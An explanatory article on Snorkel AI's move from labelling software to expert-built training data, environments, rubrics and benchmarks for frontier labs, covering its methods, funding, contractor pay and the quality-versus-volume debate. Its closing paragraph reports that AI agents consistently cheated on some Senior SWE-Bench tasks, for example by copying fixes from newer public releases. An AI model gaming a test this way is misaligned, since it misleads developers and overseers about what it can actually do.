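# Snorkel AI's move into expert-written data for training and testing frontier AI models

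## From labelling software to finished datasets

Snorkel AI is an American company that makes data for training and testing artificial intelligence. Researchers from the Stanford AI Lab founded it in 2019 to sell software that banks and other large organisations could use to label their own data. It now sells finished datasets, simulated work environments and evaluation material. Its customers include the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. When it raised $350 million in September 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) described itself as "the frontier AI data lab". Most of what is public about this change comes from the company or its chief executive, Alex Ratner.

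### Kinds of training and the data they need

A machine-learning model learns from examples. In labelled data, each example comes with its correct answer. An X-ray might be marked as showing cancer or not, and a contract clause might be marked with its type. Learning from labelled data is called supervised learning.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn from a very large body of unlabelled text. Post-training then makes the model useful, reliable or skilled at particular tasks. One kind of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, uses labelled data again. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and the model learns to produce similar answers.

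In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given the answer, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Deutscher (2026) explained in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that these datasets consist of unanswered questions, and that the human work shifts to setting the tasks and checking the results. Evaluation also needs tasks and a way to grade them, but it measures the model without changing it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used for evaluation.

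Snorkel AI's first product dealt only with labels. The products it launched in 2025 deal with all of this.

### How programmatic labelling works

Ratner joined the Stanford lab as a doctoral student in 2014, planning to work on modelling techniques. According to *How Snorkel’s Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*, by Snorkel investor Greylock, genomics researchers and radiologists at Stanford kept asking the lab for help with labelling instead. Only specialists could do that labelling, and it could take them months. Ratner told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020) that making an expert sit and label 10,000 items was "almost comical underutilization". He argued that it was better to ask a doctor what on the X-ray led to the conclusion and turn the answer into a rule.

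*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) set out the method, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) described a working system. The expert begins by writing labelling functions, short programs that each take an item and either output a label or abstain. In an example from the 2017 paper, the task is to find sentences in medical literature which state that a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two names, one function outputs "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. Another function might look the pair up in a toxicology database. Some functions will be wrong fairly often, and they will contradict one another.

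The software then estimates how accurate each function is without having the correct answers. It treats the true label as a hidden quantity and searches for the accuracies that make the observed agreements and disagreements most probable. For example, suppose three functions label every item and make their errors independently, with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%. The first two will agree on 66% of items (both right on 63%, both wrong on 3%), the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. The software can count these agreements without knowing any true labels and work out the three accuracies from them, provided that the functions are right more often than wrong.

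With the accuracies in hand, the software combines the labels as weighted votes. The same three functions serve for an illustrative case. The 90% function votes yes on some item, and the 70% and 60% functions vote no. A simple majority gives "no". In the simplest version of the 2016 model, which assumes independent errors and takes yes and no to be equally likely beforehand, each vote counts according to the odds that the function is right:

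- the 90% function: 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1 for yes
- the 70% function: 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1 for no
- the 60% function: 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1 for no

The combined odds of yes are 9/(2.33 × 1.5), about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72%, because the one good rule outweighs the two mediocre ones.

The software keeps the 72% instead of rounding it up to a yes. In the last step, it trains an ordinary machine-learning model on these probabilistic labels, so that doubtful labels influence the model less than confident ones. The trained model can classify sentences that the rules don't cover. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a sentence linking magnesium to the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. All 33 of their labelling functions abstained on it, but a neural network trained on the labels from other sentences classified it correctly.

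The weighting can fail when labelling functions don't err independently. In an extreme case from the 2017 paper, five functions always vote identically and are right half the time, while five others err independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence treats the identical votes as independent evidence, so it estimates the first five functions' accuracy at 100% and the other five's at 50%. Real users do write near-duplicate rules, so the system includes a procedure for detecting correlated functions and correcting for them. The weighting also sometimes adds little. On five applications, it improved label accuracy over a simple majority vote by between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points, and the gain was smallest where functions seldom disagreed on the same item.

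In the inventors' own user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and the models performed on average 45.5% better than those from seven hours of hand labelling. In the inventors' tests on several datasets, Snorkel's models came on average within 3.60% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. Ratner and colleagues had proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions, adding unlabelled data while keeping the labelling functions fixed reduces error at the same rate as adding hand-labelled data. People still had to label a small set for development and another for testing.

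All of this involves sorting existing items into a fixed list of categories. A labelling function can mark a contract clause as an indemnity, but it cannot write a legal question worth asking a frontier model, or its answer.

### Snorkel Flow and its customers

The company grew out of this research. Its investor Greylock dates the first funding to spring 2019 and names five co-founders: Ratner, his doctoral adviser Christopher Ré, Paroma Varma, Braden Hancock and Henry Ehrenberg. The company launched publicly in July 2020 with $15 million raised and one main product, a software platform called Snorkel Flow. A customer's specialists used it to write labelling functions for the customer's own documents, then to train and monitor models using the labelled data. If a model made errors or the categories changed, users edited the functions and ran them again, whereas with hand labelling the same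 change could mean starting over.

By August 2021 investors valued the company at $1 billion. Vanian (2021), in *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion*, reported that Ratner was targeting big companies that did not want contract or outsourced workers to label their data. Many competitors hired such workers, which Ratner said posed a privacy risk for regulated businesses such as banks. Snorkel AI said that year that a top US bank, which it did not name, had built a contract-processing application with over 99% accuracy in under 24 hours. By 2025 its named users included the bank BNY, the insurer Chubb, the retailer Wayfair and the US Air Force.

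Language models changed what these customers wanted to do, and Snorkel AI adapted its software. In 2024, while hiring four senior executives, it spoke of becoming "a foundational piece of the AI infrastructure stack". On 9 October that year it announced additions to Snorkel Flow for evaluating and fine-tuning language models. Customers were therefore still buying software and supplying the expertise themselves.

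### The launch of May 2025 and the question of its date

On 29 May 2025 Snorkel AI announced two products and a $100 million Series D funding round at a valuation of $1.3 billion. The investment firm Addition led the round, which brought the total raised since 2019 to $237 million. BNY, a customer and existing investor, also took part.

The first product, Snorkel Evaluate, was again software. It helped companies assemble benchmarks for their own use, build automatic graders that matched their standards, and find the kinds of task on which their AI systems failed. In Snorkel AI's *Building the data development platform for specialized AI* (2025), Ratner reported that Rox, a start-up making AI agents for sales teams, had raised the accuracy of its graders to over 99%, compared with 75% for the common shortcut of asking a language model to judge the output.

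The main change was Expert Data-as-a-Service, in which Snorkel AI found the experts and delivered a finished dataset made to the customer's specification. Ratner listed four areas: agents that use tools over many steps, specialist knowledge and reasoning, coding, and material that mixes text with images or video. Most of the announcement addressed ordinary enterprises. The following month, AIM Research's *Snorkel AI Bet on Expert Data, But Can They Keep Up?* placed the company behind Scale AI and Appen in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it counted among areas "Snorkel is still beginning to address".

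But Snorkel AI also said in the announcement that leading developers of language models were "already partnering" with it to create datasets, and Ratner wrote in his post that the service was "already powering" such developers. If these statements are accurate, some of this work began before 29 May 2025. Neither statement includes a starting date or the name of a developer that had bought data, so they do not establish whether Snorkel AI was working for frontier labs in 2024. The release quotes Anthropic's head of revenue, Kate Jensen, on the need for new ways to evaluate the company's Claude models. Jensen spoke of a commitment to "working with innovators like Snorkel AI" but did not confirm a purchase.

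In a September 2026 post quoted by Deutscher, Ratner gave a later date for the service's launch, describing growth "since launching our new data-as-a-service offering nearly a year ago". Counting back from 22 September 2026, that would put the launch in about September or October 2025, at least three months after the company had declared the service generally available. A Chinese-language article that draws on Reuters, *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026), also puts the launch in September but does not state the year. Deutscher writes that the company changed its business model "last year", which fits either date. In April 2026, Ratner told the podcast Chain of Thought that the business would soon have grown about tenfold "over the last eight or nine months", but he did not tie that period to a launch.

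No public statement reconciles the two dates. The gap matters because the company measures its growth from the launch, and a growth multiple means little unless readers know what the service was already earning by then.

On 19 September 2025, Business Insider published *AI training unicorn Snorkel AI just laid off 13% of its workforce*. A summary of the article on a site that tracks job losses puts the cuts at 31 of 240 employees and links them to a shift towards data-as-a-service and away from older lines of business. According to the summary, most of those laid off were software engineers, and the company largely spared its AI and research staff. That pattern would fit a company moving away from selling software, though the explanation for the cuts comes from the summary, not from a company statement.

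### What carried over

In May 2025, Ratner said the new service used the same programmatic tools for developing and labelling data that Snorkel AI had sold as software. He claimed these tools would let the company deliver better datasets, faster and with closer control over their make-up. Snorkel AI had "long been focused" on expertise inside the customer's organisation, he wrote in the launch post, and would now also supply outside expertise through a global network of specialists.

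Snorkel was now recruiting outside experts, although its 2021 sales pitch had appealed to businesses wary of outsourced labellers. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the earlier objection was to contractors reading a bank's confidential documents. Experts who write new tasks for an AI developer need not see any such documents.

In April 2026, Ratner acknowledged on Chain of Thought that Snorkel's present work was "quite a bit different" from where the company started, but said, "The through line is data." He estimated that between 40% and 50% of the time spent making a data point or an environment goes into review and quality control, "which is basically labeling." In this step, someone or something examines each output and marks whether it meets the specification.

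Ratner and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the simple form of their model, which treats labelling rules as independent, is equivalent to an older crowdsourcing model that combines votes from people of unknown reliability. The same method can therefore weigh expert reviewers' judgments as easily as the outputs of rules. Disagreements between reviewers also help the company improve its grading criteria. According to Deutscher, when two Snorkel AI reviewers score the same response differently, the criteria are usually inconsistent, and the company uses such feedback to revise them.

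Still, Ratner's estimate is one executive's figure for how staff and experts spend their time. We can't tell from it how much of the checking uses labelling functions and estimated accuracies, and how much consists of experienced people reading each other's work. By his numbers, at least half the effort now goes into producing the material, which was not part of the 2016 method.

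## What the expert network produces, and how

### The five parts of a dataset

In April 2026 Ratner told Chain of Thought that a full package of data now includes a task, an environment to do it in, a rubric, a verifier and sometimes a reference answer. A year or two earlier, he said, customers had needed little more than multiple-choice questions and an answer key. He compared the new work to sending a student to the library computer to look up references and write a book report.

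Snorkel AI worked on legal research tasks with the legal AI company Harvey for a benchmark called Big Law Bench. Ratner said such tasks might take a person 5, 10 or 15 hours. The following invented example of legal research shows how the parts work together.

The task is the instruction given to the model. Here, a factory's supplier has stopped delivering parts and blames a port strike. The model must write a long report, with citations, on whether the contract excuses the supplier.

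The environment is everything the model can consult or act on while it works. Here it holds the contract, its amendments, the two companies' emails, a search tool for court decisions and a simulated client who answers questions. These materials also make the task hard, because a later amendment removed strikes from the contract's list of excused delays, and an appeal court has reversed the decision that best supports the supplier. Snorkel AI's *Enterprise environments and training AI agents for real-world workflows* describes building whole simulated companies in a similar way, for insurance, finance, manufacturing, law, and sales and marketing. An agent in one of them may have to ask a user for missing information and follow approval rules, so it can give the right final answer and still do the job wrongly.

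The reference answer is a lawyer's report, which concludes that the supplier must pay. A grader can consult it but can't just match the model's text against it, because two good reports will differ in almost every sentence.

The rubric therefore divides the requirements for a good report into separate checks. One criterion might require the report to state that the amendment removed strikes from the clause, and another might require it not to rely on the reversed decision. Snorkel AI says one deep-research dataset averages 30 or more criteria per task, with 10 or more interactions between model and user. Deutscher reports that the criteria can run to several pages.

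With that many criteria, weighting matters. Suppose a report misses the amendment and so gives the client the wrong advice, failing two criteria out of 30. With equal weights, it scores 28/30, or 93%. If those two criteria each count ten times as much as each of the others, it scores 28/48, or 58%. Snorkel AI's *The science of rubric design* (2025) cites the weighted rubric in PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce research papers.

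The verifier applies the rubric and returns the score. A short program can check that every cited decision exists, but a language model or a lawyer has to judge whether the reasoning is sound. Snorkel AI's *The right tool for the job* distinguishes grading the finished output from grading the steps that led to it. Snorkel AI considers human grading impractical for reinforcement learning, which can involve thousands of graded attempts or more. Any mistake the automatic grader makes therefore affects what the model learns.

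Such mistakes depend partly on how developers build the verifier. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared four verifiers with human judgments on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a verifier passes work it should fail or fails work it should pass. When GPT-5.4 models did the grading, the team's own verifier improved F1 by more than 0.12 and cost less to run.

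### From a model's failure to a finished task

Production starts with something a model does badly. Most of what Snorkel AI makes is valuable only if it exposes such a weakness, Ratner told Chain of Thought, and sometimes that is all customers pay for. According to Snorkel AI's *Scaling trust* (2025), staff first ask the client how it will use the data and which failures matter most. They also need to run models on trial tasks because, in Ratner's view, even experts may misjudge where a model will struggle. A lawyer might expect a model to miss that a court decision was reversed, then find that it checks appeals reliably but overlooks an amendment.

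Researchers and subject experts then write the rubric together. They combine general checks, such as factual accuracy, with professional ones, and decide which criteria a model can grade and which need a person.

Software helps produce the material itself. Ratner says experts stay at the centre while AI speeds up every operation, from generating tasks and environments to selecting and reviewing them. He rejects the idea that a model can do all of this alone, likening it to asking a student to write the curriculum for a subject the student doesn't know. He allowed some exceptions, such as distillation, in which a larger model produces training data for a smaller one. In 张's account of an interview with Reuters, Ratner expected that all the data labs use would, for the foreseeable future, involve both people and synthetic and automated methods. In the strike case, software could plausibly draft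 the routine emails while the lawyer wrote the amendment. Ratner's statements here don't give the share of a finished task that software writes.

Before production grows, reviewers practise on examples with agreed scores, and staff compare model judges' verdicts with people's. After that, Snorkel AI says, model judges do most of the evaluation and human reviewers check their work. 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, also describes experts designing scenarios and grading standards while AI models do much of the quality control. The 40–50% of production time that Ratner attributes to review may therefore include machine time as well as people's hours.

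Competitors use similar methods. In Sacra's *Rubric-Based QC Drives 85% Accuracy*, an operations lead at Scale AI describes replacing a language model's single pass-or-fail judgment with 25 to 30 separate rubric checks. Accuracy rose from roughly 40% to about 85%.

### What reviewers' disagreements reveal

Suppose the rubric for the strike report includes the criterion "discusses the relevant case law adequately". One lawyer passes a report that cites three sound decisions, and another fails it because it omits the leading appeal. Both know the law and have read the report carefully, but the criterion doesn't define "adequately", so each applies their own standard. If the criterion instead requires the report to cite that appeal and state its outcome, the two should agree.

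*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines how medical benchmarks fail, calls this fault *subjective*. Two other faults on its list would also make reviewers disagree. A criterion may combine separate requirements, such as finding the amendment and explaining its effect, so that reviewers differ over a report that does only one of them. Or it may ask for a factual check without supplying the facts or a source.

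A pattern of disagreements is more informative than a single one, which may just mean that one reviewer was careless. A reviewer who differs from everyone else across many criteria is probably the problem, but if different pairs of reviewers keep disagreeing about the same criterion, its wording is the more likely cause.

Reviewers can also agree by chance, and statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. If two reviewers each pass 90% of reports at random, they will agree 82% of the time (both passing 81%, both failing 1%). Agreement of 85% is then only 3 points above chance, out of a possible 18. That gives a kappa of about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

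According to Snorkel AI's *Better data is built, not collected*, someone settles every disagreement and uses the decision to revise the rubric. *The science of rubric design* describes this revision as the reverse of model development. Developers keep the AI system's answers fixed, change the rubric, and measure whether agreement improves. They set some answers aside for testing to avoid fitting the rubric's wording to a handful of cases.

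Some disagreement remains after all of this. Snorkel AI cites HealthBench, a set of medical conversations whose creators selected 262 physicians from 1,021 candidates and still measured agreement of only 55% to 75%. They suggested that ambiguous criteria were one cause, along with differences in specialty and risk tolerance, which better wording may not remove. Experts can also agree closely when using a bad rubric. If nobody writes a criterion about the amendment, two lawyers can agree on every score and pass a report that gives the wrong advice. Snorkel AI accepts this and argues that a rubric must also match what the customer wants from the system.

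Rubrics are a common point of failure in outside projects too. *AcademiClaw* (2026) is a benchmark built from tasks that undergraduates submitted, and two experts reviewed each surviving candidate. Of the 150 submissions removed, 57 had defective rubrics and 13 had environments that could not be made to work. Professionals might do better than these undergraduates.

Snorkel AI gives less evidence for its own results. It reports in *Scaling trust* that agreement between model judges and human reviewers rose by 30–50% in some projects after staff refined the rubric, but it doesn't name the projects or make clear whether it means percentage points. The same post lists a rise in agreement from 37.3% to 93.95% among the company's best practices, but the company's earlier post credits that result to the researchers who made MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations. The result measures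 the effect of letting a model judge see the rubric at all.

### The experts and their terms

Snorkel AI claims its network covers more than 1,000 expert-level domains, and press accounts put its size at tens of thousands of people. Neither figure measures how many experts work in a given week. Ratner said in April 2026 that the company was producing thousands of datasets and environments every week, and sometimes every day. Each task in the scientific benchmark *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) took about ten hours of doctoral-level work. At that rate, 2,000 tasks a week would need 20,000 hours, or 4,000 people working five hours each. A network of the reported size could manage that, but Ratner did not explain what he counts as one dataset or environment.

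Snorkel AI recruits experts through its website and job boards. Its *Get paid to put your law expertise to work on frontier AI* seeks practising lawyers, legal academics and compliance specialists, and requires no experience with AI. Applicants go through a check of their identity and credentials, which usually takes a few days, and then apply for the projects they want. The work is remote and has no weekly minimum. It is open only to contractors based in the United States, and California residents are currently excluded, with no reason given.

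Snorkel AI pays by the task and states the rate in advance. *Expert Contributor Medical Contract*, a 2025 advertisement for doctors, offered $80 for each accepted question and $10 for each review of a colleague's work, with at least $20 for any question submitted. The work called for about five hours or more a week, and the advertisement suggested that contributors could easily make $80 an hour, which matches the pay for one accepted question an hour. If the company rejected one question in four and paid the minimum for it, a doctor working at that pace would average $65 an hour. Built In's *Data Annotator*, a listing for holders of master's degrees and doctorates, offered $50 per accepted question. Snorkel AI's *Expert Contributor*, a listing for lawyers, offered $10 to $100 per task.

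These rates can hardly apply to the kind of assignment Ratner described. At $100, a legal task that took ten hours would pay $10 an hour. The job on the law page is instead to write multiple-choice questions, each with one defensible answer and plausible wrong ones, and to check other people's questions. Ratner said the field had been using that format a year or two before. Snorkel AI may recruit for larger projects separately or pay for them on other terms, but its public recruitment material doesn't show what an expert earns for helping to build a full environment.

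Snorkel AI's *Power the future of specialized AI* carries positive testimonials from three contributors, including a pharmacist who calls the work challenging and rewarding. The company chose the contributors, and the page gives no acceptance rate or average earnings, so it doesn't show what the work is usually like.

### Staffing marketplaces and environment vendors

"We're not a staffing firm," Ratner told Chain of Thought. A marketplace for expert labour finds qualified people and charges for their time, so the customer, who directs the work, pays even if the results are useless. Snorkel AI sells the finished data, so it bears more of that risk, and any hour it saves through automation adds to its margin. This difference also complicates revenue comparisons between the two kinds of business. According to 張, Ratner said Snorkel's model lets it pay experts better while keeping healthy margins,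 but no published comparison of pay supports the claim that it pays better. Paying by the accepted question also passes some of the risk on to the experts, who earn less when a question takes longer than expected or fails review.

Ratner was harsher about companies that sell only environments, such as a copy of the software a sales team uses to track customers. Many of them "don't really understand how AI works", he said, without naming any. He argued that a good developer designs the task and the environment to fit each other. In the strike case, a generic legal database might not contain the reversed decision, and a generic contract folder would have no amendment to overlook. A lawyer given both ready-made could only set questions that their contents happened to support.

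*PAPERBENCHX* gives this some independent support. In that project, the same expert set up the scientific environment, wrote the task and then built the rubric. A fault in the environment sent the whole task back to the first stage, while a fault in the rubric sent it back only to the rubric step. The parts depend on one another, but developers don't have to rebuild all of them whenever one changes. An environment can also serve many tasks, which is a reason for a lab with its own experts to buy one separately.

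Other suppliers' general guides, though not written in reply to Ratner, suggest that few would defend an environment with no means of grading. Patronus AI's *RL Environments* counts the way an agent is evaluated as part of the environment. NeMo Gym, a software library for building environments, defines one as tasks, a verifier, a record of the current state and the machinery that connects the model to them. Prolific's *RL environments for agentic AI* argues that even a perfect environment isn't enough and that the quality of verifiers will be the next limit on progress. By these definitions, an environment company already sells most of what Ratner calls data. He conceded this in the interview, calling the choice of words "kind of semantics". He still objects to vendors who build the simulated software first and treat the tasks as an afterthought, but he offered no evidence of how many do.

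## The claim that quality matters more than volume

In its May 2025 launch post, Snorkel AI promised "the right data, not just more data". The company now contrasts itself with competitors more sharply on its home page: "Most data pipelines are built for volume, not difficulty." Neither statement defines quality, and the company uses the idea in at least four senses.

One aspect of quality is correctness, which means that the model can do the task with the materials supplied and that the grading passes good work and fails bad work. Another is difficulty, meaning that current models usually fail. A third is realism, or resemblance to paid work. According to Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026), most tests leave out messy surroundings, long chains of steps with goals that change along the way, and outputs too complex for a simple check. The last is coverage, which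 applies to a whole dataset and means that it contains enough of the kinds of task that a particular model gets wrong.

A task can have one of these properties without the others. Writing an email to tell a customer that parts will arrive late is realistic but too easy to teach a strong model anything, and a competition maths problem is hard but unlike office work. A broken task can also be mistaken for a hard one, because both have low pass rates. If the rubric for the port-strike report wrongly required the reversed court decision, every good report would fail and the task would look very hard. Such faults are common even in respected tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A revised edition corrected 28 of them, according to Snorkel AI (2026), which supported the revision.

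### Ratner's argument

Ratner's case, as he put it to Chain of Thought, rests on three premises:

1. Data is valuable mainly where the current model fails.
2. A model cannot fill its own blind spots, so someone has to add knowledge that it lacks.
3. Experts often misjudge where a model will fail, so they need software that helps them find out.

If all three hold, a few hard, well-checked examples should be worth more than many easy ones. Ratner went further, saying that data from the simplest crowd work, such as marking traffic lights red or green, is no longer valuable.

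He does not dismiss volume. He pointed to the company's thousands of datasets and environments a week, and said that just hiring more people could not deliver the "scale and quality and complexity" that the field needs. Snorkel AI's *GDPval+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks* describes one of the company's ready-made products, which has thousands of tasks that would take a person 5 to 10 hours each on average.

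### Why a task can be too hard

In GAEA Talks' *Why Data Decides Who Wins AI with Snorkel CEO Alex Ratner*, Ratner compared training to giving a student test questions, then more practice questions "where they had gaps". The comparison needs qualifying for reinforcement learning, because a model that always fails a task may learn nothing from it.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times and the software compares each score with the group's average. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the attempts all fail or all pass, every score equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce.

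Suppose an attempt passes with probability p and scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average score is p. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average squared score is also p, so the variance is p − p², or p(1−p). The variance is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The chance that eight attempts include at least one pass and one fail is 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸. This is 99% for a task the model passes half the time, 57% at a pass rate of 10%, and 8% at 1%.

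Some of the tests that Snorkel AI supports are that hard. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which summarizes a benchmark of professional work, reports that leading models fully pass under 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier on average. A lab that used similar tasks for pass-or-fail training would waste more than nine in ten groups.

A task's usefulness also changes as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, Sobel (2026) compared two Anthropic models on 26 of Snorkel AI's coding tasks, counting only tasks on which each model had at least three clean attempts.

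| Result across a model's attempts | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 6 tasks | 15 tasks |
| Passed sometimes | 12 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Never passed | 8 tasks | 5 tasks |

Only the tasks in the middle row, which a model solved on some attempts but not others, would give GRPO anything to learn from, and their number halved from one model to the next. Two tasks went from "never" to "every time". The counts are rough, since a model with a true pass rate of 20% on a task would still fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. Even so, they support Ratner's view that the value of data depends on the current model, and they suggest why a lab might need to keep buying data.

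Developers have ways around the problem. With a 30-point rubric, two failed reports might score 12 and 15, which gives the model a difference to learn from, though it may then collect easy points and never find the decisive contract amendment. Developers can also start with easier tasks, and Snorkel AI sells its data in tiers of difficulty. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem altogether, because the model imitates a worked answer and does not have to succeed on its own first. Each GDPval+ task includes such an answer.

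### Models that write their own training tasks

Ratner's second premise is more contested. He told Chain of Thought that, except in distillation, data a language model generates to teach itself "does not have value", though self-supervision "can help a little bit".

His comparison with a student writing the curriculum works less well when answers are easy to check. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), one model both wrote and solved programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter checked the results. The model got no reward for writing puzzles that it always or never solved. Without any human-written training tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 10.2 points across coding and maths tests. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its kind, even though the earlier models had trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples.

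Ratner's worry looks better founded when no interpreter checks the answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model set maths questions and another answer them, and treated the most common answer as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points on maths tests. But as the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

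Law and consulting have no equivalent of a code interpreter to check answers, but developers have begun to automate task-writing there too. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues gave a research agent a collection of documents and a few seed examples, and it wrote questions and verifiers based on the documents. After reinforcement learning on these tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model beat other open research agents, including specialised agents nearly ten times its size, on 9 of 10 benchmarks. In *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), which covers work closer to Snorkel AI's, Paper Instruments reports that training an open model on synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations raised its scores on six benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points. Like most of Snorkel AI's results, this is a company's assessment of its own product.

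*WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) is the largest of these efforts, with 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations. Software planned what information each task needed, used trial runs to find anything missing, and repaired the gaps. A teacher model then did the tasks, and smaller models learned from its work. One of them rose from 879 to 1565 Elo, a chess-style rating, on a test of professional work. Under the standard Elo formula, the trained model would win about 98% of direct comparisons with its earlier version. The planning and repair steps made a measurable difference to the trained models, so correctness mattered even in a large dataset built by software.

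Ratner gave his interview in April 2026, before the October work by Dai and Paper Instruments, so he was not replying to it. His general answer still applies to part of this evidence. Dai's method relies on a teacher, which makes it distillation, and the same may be true of *DR Tulu 2* if the agent writing the tasks was stronger than the model learning from them. Ratner could also point out that an interpreter or a set of documents brings in information from outside the model. But if those count as "new expertise", it no longer follows from his premise that a lab must hire experts to write tasks. If they don't, the experiments are evidence against his premise, at least for smaller models.

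The case for human-written data is stronger for frontier models. Most of these experiments helped small or mid-sized open models catch up with existing systems. The lab with the strongest model has no better model to copy, and in subjects without automatic checks it has few reliable sources of correction other than people.

### Whether experts can predict failures

The third premise is plausible, but the public evidence for it is indirect. Ratner cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A more specific hint comes from Yuexing Hao's MedPAIR project, described in a talk that Snorkel AI summarised. The project compared which sentences in a clinical question physicians and language models considered relevant, and they agreed on only 50% to 60% of the labels. A doctor who expects a model to miss the same details as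 a colleague may therefore be wrong.

Models' abilities are also uneven across fields. On Snorkel AI's leaderboards, Anthropic and OpenAI models take all of the top five places on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but none of the top five on the company's insurance-underwriting test, where Grok 4.7 leads with 30.5%. The coding results would have been a poor guide to the underwriting results, though the company may not have run every model on every test.

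None of this measures how often experts wrongly predict where a model will fail. A direct test would have lawyers or doctors forecast a model's failures before anyone ran it. Any data supplier can run a model to find its failures, and a lab can do the same with models it hasn't released. The premise that experts guess wrong is a good argument for testing during production, but it doesn't show that Snorkel AI's software finds failures better than anyone else's.

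### What small datasets have achieved

Research on small, carefully chosen datasets is often taken as proof that quality matters more than volume. The best-known early example is *LIMA* by Zhou and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. Human judges rated the model's responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. In separate tests on a smaller model, filtering the data for quality improved results, but using up to 16 times as much data from the same source did not.

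Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, separated the effect of selection from that of quantity more cleanly. They began with 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American maths competition, a model trained on the chosen 1,000 scored 50.0%, compared with 36.7% for a model trained on a random 1,000. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, or one more problem solved than with the chosen 1,000. Careful selection therefore gave nearly the same result with far less computing. But the extra data did not lower the score, and the team needed the 59,000 to choose from. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye and colleagues reached 57.1% on the same competition with 817 examples, compared with 6.5% for a model trained on about 100,000 less carefully chosen ones.

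The usual explanation for why small datasets work is that the models had already learned the mathematics in their original training, and the examples taught them to reason at length. This fits awkwardly with Ratner's argument that data is valuable for supplying knowledge the model lacks. The tests also involved imitating written answers, mostly to questions with one correct result, rather than agents working through a simulated company's files. None of them used Snorkel AI's data.

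Later work on agents has again relied on large volumes of data, but with filtering. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* collected 258,000 attempts by a large model at 51,000 coding tasks and ran tests to identify the 155,000 that passed. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this data solved 59.4% of SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, the best result among models of up to that size trained on open data. Dai found that adding tasks brought diminishing returns, at a rate that varied between models. A lab that already has plenty of ordinary tasks may therefore gain more from better ones, but it has to measure for each model when that becomes true.

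### Snorkel AI's own training test

The most direct public evidence about Snorkel AI's data comes from the company itself. In November 2026, it reported training an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,105 tasks from its GDPval+ series, using about 102,000 attempts, or roughly 92 per task. It tested the model on the public portion of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments. That portion has 220 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *GDPval*. The pass rate rose from 31.9% to 40.7%, equivalent to about 19 more tasks. A language model judge preferred the trained model's work to that of human experts in 44.0% of comparisons, up from 36.4%.

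This shows that a model can improve after training on about a thousand Snorkel AI tasks. The company credits the expert-built data in combination with a second ingredient, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the tasks caused. GDPval+ also imitates the GDPval test, so some of the gain could come from practice with the test's format, which might not help with other work.

*EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), a rival supplier's experiment, addressed that second problem. Training in one expert-built environment raised an open model's pass rate on unseen tasks of the same kind from 25.37% to 36.76%, and raised its scores on three outside benchmarks by 4.5% to 7.4%. The researchers think realistic workflows and expert-written rubrics contributed, but they say only that the result is consistent with this explanation.

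To compare quality with volume, someone would have to train two copies of a model at equal cost, one on Snorkel AI's tasks and one on a larger, cheaper set such as Dai's, then test both on tasks unlike those in either set. No such independent comparison is publicly known for any Snorkel AI dataset.

### Public benchmarks and who pays for them

Snorkel AI's public benchmarks show more convincingly that it can help make hard tests. It led the development of Senior SWE-Bench, released in July 2026 with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The tasks include adding features from realistic instructions and investigating bugs that appear only when the program runs. The code must also follow the existing project's conventions. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%. The company removed five tasks from the score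 after detecting agents consistently cheating, for example by copying the fix from a newer public release of the software.

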